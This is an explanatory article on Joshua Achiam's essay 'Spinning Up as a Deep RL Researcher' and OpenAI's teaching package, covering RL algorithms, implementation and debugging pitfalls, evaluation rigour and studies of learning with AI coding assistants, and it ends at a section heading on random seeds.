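# Joshua Achiam's essay "Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher"

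## Where the essay came from and what it assumes the reader knows

*Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, by Joshua Achiam, is an essay of advice for people who want to do research in deep reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which neural networks learn to act by trial and error. Achiam, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, dated it 13 October 2018, and OpenAI published it that November as part of a free teaching package, Spinning Up in Deep RL. He mainly advises readers to learn the field by writing the core algorithms from scratch, starting with the simplest, and trying them on small tasks where mistakes show up within minutes. He then discusses how to choose a research project and how to run experiments carefully enough that a claimed improvement is real.

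At the time, Achiam worked on OpenAI's safety team and was a doctoral student under Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, according to OpenAI's note on the author. Achiam had already published on safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent learn from its errors without making dangerous ones. Achiam later led OpenAI's mission alignment team from September 2024 and became the company's chief futurist, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left OpenAI by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

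### Reinforcement learning in one small example

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated task or game, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. In CartPole, a small environment that Achiam recommends for testing, a cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. *Cart Pole*, the Farama Foundation's reference page for the current version, traces the task to work by Barto, Sutton and Anderson.

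*Part 1* of the introduction to RL in OpenAI's package defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a description that may leave something out. In CartPole, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the agent sees all of it. If the environment hid the two velocities, the agent would have only an observation, and it could not tell whether the pole was swinging back up or falling.

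At each step the agent takes one of two actions, push left or push right, and receives a reward of 1. An episode starts with the pole almost upright and ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out. A trajectory is the record of one episode's states, actions and rewards in order, and the return is the sum of the rewards. If the pole falls at step 30, the return is 30.

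Many algorithms use a discounted return instead, which counts later rewards for less. LaBRI's *Basic concepts*, a set of teaching slides, gives the formula, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

discounted return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the 30-step episode is worth about 26 and a 500-step episode about 99. The agent still gains by keeping the pole up longer, but steps far in the future hardly affect what it does now.

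A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. In CartPole it might be a neural network that takes in the four numbers and outputs a probability of pushing right, say 0.7. A value function estimates the return to expect from a given state if the agent follows a particular policy from then on. An upright pole has a high value under a policy that balances well, but a very low value under one that always pushes left, because always pushing left drops the pole almost at once. An action-value function estimates the return from taking a particular action in a given state and following the policy afterward. When the pole is toppling to the right, pushing right brings the cart back under it, so that action has the higher value for any competent policy.

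"Deep" means that neural networks represent the policy, the value function or both, as Liu explains in *0. RL Basics*. Liu also lists how RL differs from supervised learning, in which a network trains on examples labelled with the right answer. An RL agent's actions change what data it sees next, its goal is long-term performance, and often nobody tells it which action was correct. In CartPole, for example, every step earns the same reward of 1, including the step with the push that made the pole fall, so the agent can discover its mistake only by comparing episodes that ended early with episodes that lasted.

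### Why newcomers found the field hard in 2018

Beginners in 2018 had plenty to read. The essay's reference list has 47 entries, including courses from University College London and Berkeley and the lectures of a "Deep RL Bootcamp". But Achiam says the material was too new for anyone to have marked out a clear path through it.

In the package's *Introduction*, OpenAI wrote that students needed mathematics, programming and ordinary deep learning before they could begin. After that they needed an overview of the field (what researchers studied, why it mattered and what they had already done) and careful teaching in how to turn an algorithm on paper into working code. Deep RL had no standard textbook, so students had to piece the overview together from papers and lecture series.

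OpenAI called learning to write the code "painful". The paper that introduced an algorithm often omitted or obscured design details the algorithm depended on. Public code had to contain those details, but it was often hard to read. Libraries such as garage, rllib and OpenAI's own Baselines served people already in the field. Their developers had built each algorithm into a larger framework, making many choices that suited the framework but didn't help learners. To see how a single equation became a line of code, a learner had to dig through layers of shared functions.

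### OpenAI's reasons for the package

OpenAI wrote in the *Introduction* that one of the questions it heard most often was "If I want to contribute to AI safety, how do I get started?" Its answer was to study deep learning and deep RL, because it expected deep learning, and deep RL specifically, to play central roles in powerful AI. Safety methods have to work with the technology that people build, so anyone who wants to devise such methods should learn that technology. The advice depends on OpenAI's forecast, which it made four years before ChatGPT.

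In the launch post, OpenAI instead presented Spinning Up mainly as a way for anyone to become a skilled practitioner. It traced the idea to its Scholars and Fellows training programmes, where people with little or no background in machine learning had progressed quickly once they had good guidance. So many people had asked how to learn RL from scratch that OpenAI decided to write down the advice it had been giving informally. The post mentions AI safety as one of the research areas in which competence in RL can help. In the *Introduction*, OpenAI went much further, telling readers that if they became expert in this material they could "make a difference on AI safety".

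Achiam barely mentions safety in the essay. He names eight research topics that a newcomer might explore, from sample efficiency (learning from less experience) to settings with several agents, but safety is not one of them. The word "safety" appears only in the title of a careers guide by Catherine Olsson and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Achiam recommends at the end. He teaches readers how to do deep RL research, and the connection between that and safety depends on OpenAI's argument in the *Introduction*.

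OpenAI also intended several pieces of the package for people in professions unrelated to engineering, though clearly not this essay. It believed AI safety would need such people, and that they would have to understand the technology well enough to make informed decisions.

### The five parts of Spinning Up

The package consists of:

- an introduction to RL in three chapters, which cover the key concepts, the kinds of algorithm, and policy optimisation (improving a policy by adjusting it directly);
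- the essay;
- a list of important papers under thirteen headings, one of them for safety and another for reproducibility and critique;
- a repository of short, separate programs, each implementing one algorithm;
- exercises, with one problem set on the basics of implementation, one on the ways algorithms fail, and some open-ended challenges.

The essay fills about six of the some 150 pages in Achiam's full manual, *Spinning Up Documentation* (2020), and comes between the introduction and the list of papers. This position suits the essay because it lays out a route to original research for a reader who has just learned the vocabulary.

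The code at launch covered six algorithms. The simplest was vanilla policy gradient (VPG), which makes actions more likely when they led to a high return. The others, TRPO, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, were more elaborate. In the essay, Achiam tells readers to write five algorithms themselves, but two of those, DQN and A2C, have no Spinning Up version for a learner to check against.

OpenAI wanted the programs to be as simple as possible while still working reasonably well. The six share almost no code, so a student can read one without opening the others, and they follow a common layout, so a student who understands one can move easily to the next. To keep them short, OpenAI left out some of the tricks that other versions use, such as rescaling the agent's observations, at some loss of performance. The programs do roughly what they should but do not always match the best published results, and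 OpenAI cautioned researchers against using them as baselines in scientific comparisons.

### What a reader should know before starting

Achiam begins with the mathematics a reader should know. He lists random variables, Bayes' theorem, the chain rule of probability, expected values, standard deviations and importance sampling from probability and statistics. He also lists gradients from calculus, with Taylor series as optional. He doesn't mention linear algebra, although anyone who has worked with neural networks will have encountered it.

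Most of these tools have a direct use in RL. The return in CartPole varies from one episode to the next, because the starting position varies and the policy itself may choose at random, so the agent's goal has to be the highest *expected* return. A gradient shows how a small change to each weight in the policy network would alter that expected return, and so which way to adjust the weights. Importance sampling lets a programmer estimate an average under one probability distribution, p, from samples that came from another, q:

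E_p[f(x)] = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · f(x) ]

Suppose an old policy pushed right in some state with probability 0.5 and a new policy would do so with probability 0.6. Each push to the right from that state in the old data then counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times towards an estimate for the new policy. This weighting lets an algorithm get some further use from data that an earlier policy collected.

The deep learning section is longer, but Achiam asks for less depth. Readers should know the standard network architectures, from plain layered networks to recurrent, convolutional and attention-based ones, along with the usual methods of regularisation (which discourages a network from memorising its training data), normalisation and optimisation. They don't need to know every special trick, but Achiam singles out the reparameterisation trick, which means writing a random choice as a formula with separate noise,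 for instance action = mean + spread × noise. The randomness is then all in the noise term, so a program can compute gradients for the mean and the spread.

Achiam expects readers to know a deep learning library, either TensorFlow or PyTorch, well enough to write a simple supervised learning program with confidence. They should also know what states, actions, trajectories, policies, rewards, value functions and action-value functions are in RL. Readers who enjoy theory can also study monotonic improvement theory, which covers updates guaranteed not to make a policy worse, and the classical algorithms that came before deep RL.

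None of this requires a degree, but someone new to machine learning has to study deep learning elsewhere before most of Achiam's advice becomes usable. In the *Introduction*, OpenAI called the package a "missing middle step", which describes the essay much better than the resource for "anyone" that the company promised in its launch post.

These prerequisites make up "The Right Background", the first of the essay's four main parts. "Learn by Doing" covers writing and debugging the algorithms. "Developing a Research Project" describes three ways to find an idea: improve an existing method, work on an unsolved benchmark, or pose a new problem. "Doing Rigorous Research in RL" explains how to test whether the idea works.

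### Release, upkeep and ageing software

OpenAI released Spinning Up on 8 November 2018 and quickly fixed bugs and installation problems over the next three weeks. In April 2019 it reviewed the package, as promised at launch, and found that users wanted versions of the code in libraries other than TensorFlow 1, more use of open-source environments, and more algorithms, especially DQN. Three users, Kashif Rasul, Kai Arulkumaran and Misha Laskin, had already written their own PyTorch versions of Spinning Up algorithms.

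OpenAI released its own PyTorch version in January 2020. It said the other two requests would be the next priorities if it ever updated the package again, but it had no plans to do so. It put the package into maintenance mode, promising to fix only breaking bugs. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed about 10,800 stars (users' bookmarks) and 245 open issues for the repository, with the last code change in August 2024.

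Much of the software that Spinning Up depends on has since been superseded. The installation guide in Achiam's 2020 manual calls for Python 3.6, which is long out of support, and OpenAI Gym, the collection of environments that included CartPole. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which programs import under a new name. The original half of the code needs a TensorFlow version below 2.0, according to the dependency list at Ecosyste.ms. Many of the package's examples also rely on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that was then proprietary and free only for students and trial users.

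The essay has aged better than the code because it contains no programs and names few tools, but its list of test environments is out of date. Achiam recommends CartPole-v0, which stops an episode after 200 steps, for a maximum score of 200. The current version, CartPole-v1, raises both limits to 500, so a learner comparing results with an old tutorial has to check which version it used.

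## Writing the core algorithms from scratch and reading their papers

In "Learn by Doing", Achiam tells readers to write as many of the core algorithms as they can, aiming for the shortest correct version of each. He calls this "by far the best way" to learn how the algorithms work and how each one tends to perform. He recommends starting with the simplest, because a beginner who starts with a complicated algorithm will probably break something and lose weeks looking for the fault. He advises anyone stuck this way to write a simpler algorithm before returning to the harder one.

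Achiam recommends writing five algorithms, in roughly this order: vanilla policy gradient (VPG), deep Q-network (DQN), advantage actor-critic (A2C), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). He estimates that the simplest version of any of them fits in 250 to 300 lines of code, and a bare VPG in about 80. He advises writing single-threaded code, which does one thing at a time, before writing a parallel version of at least one algorithm.

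### What each algorithm adds

VPG adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays some episodes, and the program then changes the policy network's weights, θ, in the direction that raises the expected return, J:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here R is the return of an episode, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step t. Each ∇ log π term is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Multiplying by R makes this change larger for actions from episodes with higher returns.

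The smallest possible case has one state, two actions, episodes of one step and a single weight. The policy picks the first action with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0. At that point the derivative of log π is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. If the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, the expected gradient is

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (−0.5 × 0) = 0.25

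A step of size 1 moves θ to 0.25, which raises the probability of the first action from 0.50 to about 0.56. More steps push that probability towards 1.

A real program can't compute the expectation, so it has to estimate it from the actions it tries. A single trial here gives a gradient of 0.5 if the agent picks the first action and 0 if it picks the second. The average is right, but each estimate is off by 0.25, and the noise is far worse in a task with hundreds of steps. A learner who codes VPG sees this noise and writes the basic loop (act, record, compute returns, update the policy) that A2C and PPO also use.

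DQN has no policy network. It learns the value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest value, with an occasional random choice so that it keeps exploring. After each step it moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

Suppose that in CartPole the network's estimated value for a push is 8, the push earns a reward of 1, and the best next action has an estimated value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the estimate should rise. If the push made the pole fall, there is no next state and the target is just 1. DQN also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, and it computes targets with an older copy of the network so that they don't shift at every update. The learner practices reusing old data and handling the ends of episodes, where mistakes are easy to make.

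A2C adds a learned value function to the policy gradient. It multiplies each ∇ log π term by the advantage, which is the outcome minus the value function's prediction. In the two-action example, an accurate value function predicts 0.5. The first action has an advantage of 0.5 and the second has −0.5, so a single trial gives a gradient of exactly 0.25 whichever action the agent picks. Real value functions are imperfect, so they reduce the noise without removing it. A2C also runs several copies of the environment in step, which makes it a natural choice for a first parallel program.

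PPO tries to get several updates out of each batch of data. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data, so PPO applies the importance sampling weight, the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one. If the ratio strays far from 1, the old data become a poor guide, so PPO limits what the policy can gain by straying:

objective = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

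A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If an action's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, the ratio ρ is 1.5. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2, and the objective takes the smaller, 1.2. Raising the probability beyond 0.6 therefore doesn't increase the objective. If the action was a bad one, with A = −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, which isn't clipped, so the next update can still lower the probability.

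DDPG handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. DQN's method fails here because a program can't compare the values of infinitely many torques. DDPG instead trains a policy network to output the torque with the highest estimated value, by following the gradient of the learned value function with respect to the action. It reuses DQN's memory of past steps and slowly updated network copies. Leaving DDPG until last makes sense because the learner has already written most of its parts by then.

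### What to take from a paper and what to leave

Writing RL code that works requires a detailed understanding of the algorithm, because broken code usually runs without an error message. Achiam therefore expects learners to spend much of their time reading papers and other people's code.

Achiam tells learners to study a paper's ablations, the experiments in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method at a time. These show which parts and settings matter most, and so where to look first when something goes wrong. The supplementary material often gives the network's size and the optimiser's settings, and he advises learners to match these to improve their chances of getting the algorithm to work.

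Achiam also warns against copying every detail of a paper, because some papers use more tricks than the algorithm needs. The original DDPG paper uses a complex network, a special scheme for setting the starting weights, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Some of the best reported DDPG results came from simpler networks. The paper on A3C, the predecessor of A2C, has several agents update a shared network, each whenever it is ready, but synchronised updates turned out to work about as well. He also warns against copying the structure that libraries share between algorithms, which someone writing a single algorithm doesn't need.

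These two pieces of advice are hard to follow together, because a learner should match the details but drop the unnecessary ones, and a beginner can't easily tell which are unnecessary. PPO is the best example of how much this matters, because researchers have analyzed its components more than once.

### What Engstrom and colleagues found inside PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares PPO with its predecessor TRPO, which explicitly constrains how far the policy moves in one update. It identifies nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely describes, such as rescaling rewards and observations and reducing the learning rate during training.

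They first tested four of the nine: clipping the value function, rescaling rewards, using a special scheme for setting the initial weights, and shrinking the learning rate. They trained agents with all 16 combinations on two simulated walking robots, using five random seeds each and searching for the best learning rate every time. The last three made a significant difference, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores.

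Engstrom and colleagues then separated the additions from the algorithms. They trained at least 80 agents for each average below.

| Algorithm | Additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

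Without the additions, PPO did no better than TRPO on Walker2d and only slightly better on Hopper. PPO with the additions but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but no additions on all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the unclipped version, because the researchers searched for its best mix of additions and gave ordinary PPO the standard mix. Even so, most of PPO's advantage over TRPO seems to have come from code that a reader of the paper might never learn about.

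They also showed that clipping doesn't reliably keep the probability ratios between the new and old policies within the limit its formula suggests. At the start of each round of updates the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. One large step can then carry a ratio well past the limit. In their Humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded it.

This supports Achiam's advice to study existing code as well as papers, since no appendix would have revealed all nine additions. But it makes his warning about the "engineering details" of libraries riskier to follow, because a learner trying to write the shortest version could easily mistake reward rescaling for one of those details and leave it out.

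PPO without the additions scored only moderately lower than full PPO, though, by 15 to 17% on the three tasks. A learner whose short version falls that far behind may still have written the algorithm correctly.

### Whether a short version can be faithful

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) starts with a fictional student who gets PPO working on CartPole but gets stuck on Atari games and simulated robots. It then lists the details needed to reproduce OpenAI's final PPO code: 13 for any task, nine for Atari, nine for continuous actions, five for networks with memory, and one for actions that have several discrete parts.

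The resulting PPO programs are only slightly longer than the 250 to 300 lines that Achiam suggested. The basic version has 322 lines, the Atari version 339 and the version for continuous actions 331, each in a single file. In the post's benchmarks, on three Atari and three simulated robot environments with three seeds each, the programs' results closely matched those of the original code. The hard part is finding out what the code has to include, which here meant going through years of revisions to OpenAI's repository.

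Some small details matter. Atari pixel values range from 0 to 255, and the code divides them by 255. When the bloggers left this out, the first update changed the policy drastically. Other details seem to do nothing useful. One step makes the agent press the fire button at the start of certain games, and nobody the bloggers knew of at OpenAI or DeepMind could say where it came from. Neither Engstrom's group nor a larger 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues found that clipping the value function helped, and the 2021 study suggested that it hurt performance.

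A version faithful to OpenAI's code can be less correct than a short one. When CartPole-v1 reaches its time limit with the pole still upright, a program should estimate the reward the agent would have gone on to collect, but OpenAI's code treats the episode as if the pole had fallen. A post in the ICLR Blog Track describes this as a flaw but reproduces it for fidelity. Achiam asked for the shortest *correct* version, so a learner following that advice should fix it.

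It's also unclear which version of an algorithm a learner should follow. On the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored about 275 in the original paper, 114 with OpenAI's revised 2018 code, and 409 with the final 2020 code.

OpenAI had already set a lower standard, "reasonably good", for its own teaching code in the design notes of *Spinning Up in Deep RL*. It dropped some regularisation terms from the original SAC code, and gave DDPG, TD3 and SAC the same update schedule so that students could compare them more easily. In ICLR Blog Track's table of published scores, Spinning Up's PPO reaches about 2,500 on both Hopper and Walker2d, compared with 2,449 and 3,142 for OpenAI's final research code. The comparison is rough because the simulator versions differ, but "reasonably good" looks like a fair description.

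That standard suits someone learning how PPO works, but OpenAI had good reason to warn researchers against using the code in scientific comparisons, because a weak PPO baseline is easy to beat.

### When an AI can write the code

Achiam wrote his advice before AI agents could produce all five programs on request. A learner might now reasonably prefer to read those programs instead of writing their own. Several experiments in 2026 tested what people retain when an AI writes code for them. None involved RL, but they bear on his assumption that writing a program teaches more than obtaining one.

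Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 Python programmers to learn Trio, a library none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with instructions and web search, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), and the AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had encountered a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think these programmers learned the library by solving those errors.

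Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions. Retyping the AI's code by hand gave no better scores than pasting it, so someone learning PPO may gain little from copying out another person's version.

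Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closer to present practice in *(Im)Paired Programming* by using an agent that edits files directly. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used the agent, while the others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. The agent's users built better games but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. The two groups then did about equally well at extending their games without the agent, as the agent's users started from better code but knew it less well. Students who checked the agent's changes file by file understood their code better than those who accepted everything, but less well than the average student in the chatbot group.

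Both of these experiments tested people on the same day. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues, 2026) tested them again after 48 hours. In that experiment, 55 first-year students did three short tasks in the language C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the web-search group 69%. But the ChatGPT group remembered less about the tasks, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. The web-search group also spent longer on the tasks, about 24 minutes against 16, so the experiment can't show whether they remembered more because they had thought harder or because they had spent more time.

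AI help can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.21 higher a week later. Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work submitted much better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without help. Reading about gene editing differs from programming, and students again chose how to use the AI. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of them.

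*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, cites trials with 1,222 participants that support the same conclusion. AI help improved people's immediate work but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

For a learner following the essay, the evidence favours writing the algorithm by hand and using AI to explain an equation or criticise a finished attempt. The evidence is indirect, because the trials used sessions of an hour or two, tested people within a week at most, and included no one who was trying to become a researcher. It also doesn't settle whether the knowledge is still worth having. Shen and Tamkin argue that people who supervise AI-written code need to be able to find its mistakes. Many mistakes are possible in PPO. ICLR Blog Track lists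 common ones, such as training on whole episodes instead of fixed-length segments, or drawing training samples in a way that leaves some of the data unused. A program with either mistake will still run and may well learn CartPole.

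## Finding bugs, choosing a project and testing results

Achiam warns that broken RL code "almost always fails silently", meaning that the program runs but the agent never learns the task. In the two-action example, a correct first step moved θ to 0.25 and raised the probability of the good action from 0.50 to about 0.56. A programmer can easily get the sign wrong here. Deep learning libraries normally minimise, so maximising the return requires putting a minus sign in front of it. With the wrong sign, the same step moves θ to −0.25 and the probability falls to about 0.44. More steps push it towards 0. Python raises no error, because every value is still a valid probability.

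A reversed sign is one of the easier bugs to notice because it makes the average reward fall steadily. Many other bugs only weaken learning, so their effects look much like those of a hard task, a bad learning rate or an unlucky random seed. The programmer has no list of right answers to check against, and an agent that acts badly also collects worse data for its next update.

According to Achiam, the usual bug is a wrong equation, a calculation on the wrong distribution, or data going to the wrong place. For example, a PPO program that reuses old data without the importance sampling weight is calculating on the wrong distribution. Sometimes the only way to find such a bug is to read the code critically, knowing exactly what each line should do.

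### A planted bug in DDPG

Exercise 2.2 in OpenAI's *Exercises* demonstrates a silent failure. Learners run DDPG with three seeds for the correct program and three for one with a planted bug, and each run takes about ten minutes. They then plot the results and try to find the bug without looking at the correct network code.

OpenAI's *Solution to Exercise 2.2* traces the failure to the shape of an array. DDPG's value network should return a plain list with one value for each step in the batch. The buggy version returns these values as a column. When a program adds a list of five numbers to a column of five, TensorFlow and PyTorch "broadcast" the two, repeating each until it fills a table of 25 numbers, and don't report an error.

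Take a batch of two steps, with rewards of 1 and 5 and estimated next-state values of 10 and 20. With γ = 0.99, the correct targets are 1 + 9.9 = 10.9 and 5 + 19.8 = 24.8. The buggy program computes four targets:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Next value 10 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Next value 20 | 20.8 | 24.8 |

It then trains the first estimate towards both numbers in the first row, which average 12.9, and the second towards both in the second row, which average 22.8. Each step now gets credit for the batch's average reward, 3, instead of its own reward. In a batch of 100 steps, an action's own reward would have only a hundredth of the weight in that average.

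The program also mixes up the markers that show where episodes ended, so a step that ended in a fall gets nearly the same target as if the episode had continued. OpenAI found that the buggy program still learns something in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, because peculiarities of that environment partly cancel the errors. One such peculiarity is probably that HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so there are no markers of falls to mix up. The program fails completely in almost every other environment.

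The fix is a single operation that turns the column back into a list. OpenAI also asks, as a bonus question, whether any hyperparameters would have hidden the bug. A batch size of 1 would have hidden it, because the table would then have only one cell.

### A debugging procedure

Achiam's debugging advice amounts to the following steps:

1. Start in a simple environment, such as CartPole, InvertedPendulum, FrozenLake, or HalfCheetah cut from 1,000 steps to 100 or 250. Leave Atari games and the Humanoid robot until the program works on the simplest possible task.
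2. Keep each test under about five minutes on your own computer. Tests this small don't need a graphics processor.
3. If the agent doesn't learn, look hard for a bug before adjusting hyperparameters.
4. At every iteration, log the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the returns, episode lengths and value estimates. Also log the losses and a measure of exploration, such as how random the policy's choices are.
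5. Watch videos of the agent now and then.
6. Once the results look promising, try a second environment.
7. Only then move to harder tasks, where a run may take from a few hours to a couple of days and a graphics processor or a 32-core machine may help.

The third step assumes the hyperparameters are close to those in papers and standard code. The sixth step matters because a program with a serious bug can still work in one environment. Exercise 2.2 is a good example because HalfCheetah is one of the environments in Achiam's first step.

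Videos of an agent can reveal failures that don't show up in its returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to make Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, curl up and flail. This earned a return of about 130, so the learning curve looked like progress even though the robot wasn't really swimming.

The policy gradient "loss" is a poor sign of progress, although someone used to supervised learning would check it first. In VPG it is the average of −R · log π, where R is the return and π is the probability of the action taken. Suppose a CartPole policy gives its actions a probability of 0.5. If episodes return 30, the loss is about 21. If the agent improves and episodes return 200, with the probabilities unchanged, the loss rises to about 139.

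The loss can also fall while the agent gets worse. With advantages in place of returns, an action with an advantage of −1 contributes log π, which falls without limit as that action becomes less likely. OpenAI's *Extra Material* explains that the loss has the right gradient only at the current policy, on data from that policy. After the first step, the loss is no longer connected to performance, and lowering it further on the same batch usually ruins the policy. OpenAI advises caring only about the average return. Achiam's list still includes losses, which makes sense for the value function because its loss measures how wrong its predictions are.

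### What debugging cost Matthew Rahtz

Achiam cites Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). As a side project, Rahtz reimplemented a method from OpenAI and DeepMind that trains an agent on human feedback instead of a fixed reward. A second network, the reward predictor, learns from people's judgments of short video clips.

Rahtz expected the project to take three months and thought that estimate was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Getting the program to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. Cloud computing cost about $850 for 442 GPU hours and 7,700 CPU core hours, and Rahtz also used a university cluster.

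Rahtz took a couple of months to find one bug. Rahtz had rescaled the observations for the policy but forgotten to rescale them for the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy looked fine, so nothing obvious pointed to the cause. Later, Rahtz corrected a mistake in how the predictor used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the correction broke training completely.

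Rahtz's account supports Achiam's five-minute limit. When a test takes seconds, trying an idea is faster than thinking it through. But Rahtz's runs could take ten hours, and testing one guess a night wasted weeks. Rahtz became more productive by thinking longer before each run and keeping a detailed log. Rahtz also recommended recording as many measurements as possible, after ignoring a small, unexplained drop in speed. A bug had caused the drop, and it went unfixed for several months.

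This was a single project by one person, and it combined several components, which Rahtz advises others to avoid doing. Achiam's five algorithms are simpler and should take less time, but a beginner will probably still spend more time debugging than writing code.

### Three ways to find a project

Rahtz had aimed to get better at research, but by the end felt much better at engineering and not much better at research. The harder part of research seemed to be finding ideas that were both interesting and feasible. Rahtz suggested reading influential papers and writing critiques of them, or extending a paper that came with clean code.

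Achiam advises readers to start choosing a project by finding a paper they enjoy and following its citations to unsolved problems. He then describes three kinds of project.

The easiest kind of project for a novice is improving an existing method. Achiam thinks reimplementing algorithms helps a lot here, because it shows how they are fragile. Such a project can finish within a few months, but the change may bring no improvement, which ends the project with no clear sign of what to try next.

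A researcher can instead attack a benchmark that nobody has solved. Achiam's example is an agent that performs as well on new levels of a Sonic the Hedgehog game as on the levels it trained on. Such a project takes from several months to more than a year and may be impossible without a major breakthrough. Achiam thinks even a failed attempt often produces insights for the next project.

The last option is to define a new problem. Achiam doesn't estimate how long this takes, and he says such problems are hard to look for. A researcher who finds one will probably also have to design the benchmark, which can be a huge challenge.

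Whichever they choose, researchers should check thoroughly that nobody has already done the work. Achiam also warns them not to rush out unfinished results to claim an idea first.

Improving an existing method is the most realistic project for a newcomer, but it also needs the strongest evidence, because the gains are often small and differences between random seeds can easily produce gains of that size.

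### What counts as an improvement

Achiam expects a new method to beat the strongest existing algorithm on the same tasks. On a new task, the method should be compared with the most reliable algorithm that could plausibly do well there. Researchers who implement this comparison algorithm, or baseline, themselves should spend as much time tuning it as they spend tuning their own method. They should also keep everything else as equal as possible, including network size.

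Henderson's group ran PPO on HalfCheetah with two network sizes. It scored 2,201 on average with two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. A researcher who gave PPO the larger network and left the other settings alone could beat it even with a poor algorithm.

They also ran three public versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters. The original code averaged 1,939, and the other two versions averaged 834 and 205. A new method that scored 1,500 would easily beat those two but lose to the original code.

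Researchers also have to measure each method's score the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined CURL, which had appeared to beat an older method, DER, on Atari games. CURL's published scores used a maximum over several evaluations, while DER's came from the end of training. When both were measured the same way, DER was probably better.

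Achiam tells researchers to launch new runs of every method after tuning, and to commit in advance to reporting whatever results they get. He calls this a weak form of preregistration, the practice of publishing a study's plan before collecting data. The new runs are needed because choosing the best tuning result favors lucky runs. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings once each, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 between seeds. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1,500 points too high. New runs remove this bias.

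Henderson's group noted that papers at the time often reported only the best few of several runs. Islam, Henderson and colleagues found in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) that several well-known code collections included tools for finding the best random seed.

Finally, Achiam asks for ablations. If a method has four new parts, a higher total score doesn't show which of them helped, so the researcher has to test each part separately. With ten seeds, testing the full method and four versions that each lack one part takes 50 runs, and testing every combination takes 160. The findings of Engstrom's group on PPO suggest that these tests are worth running.

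### Whether three seeds are enough

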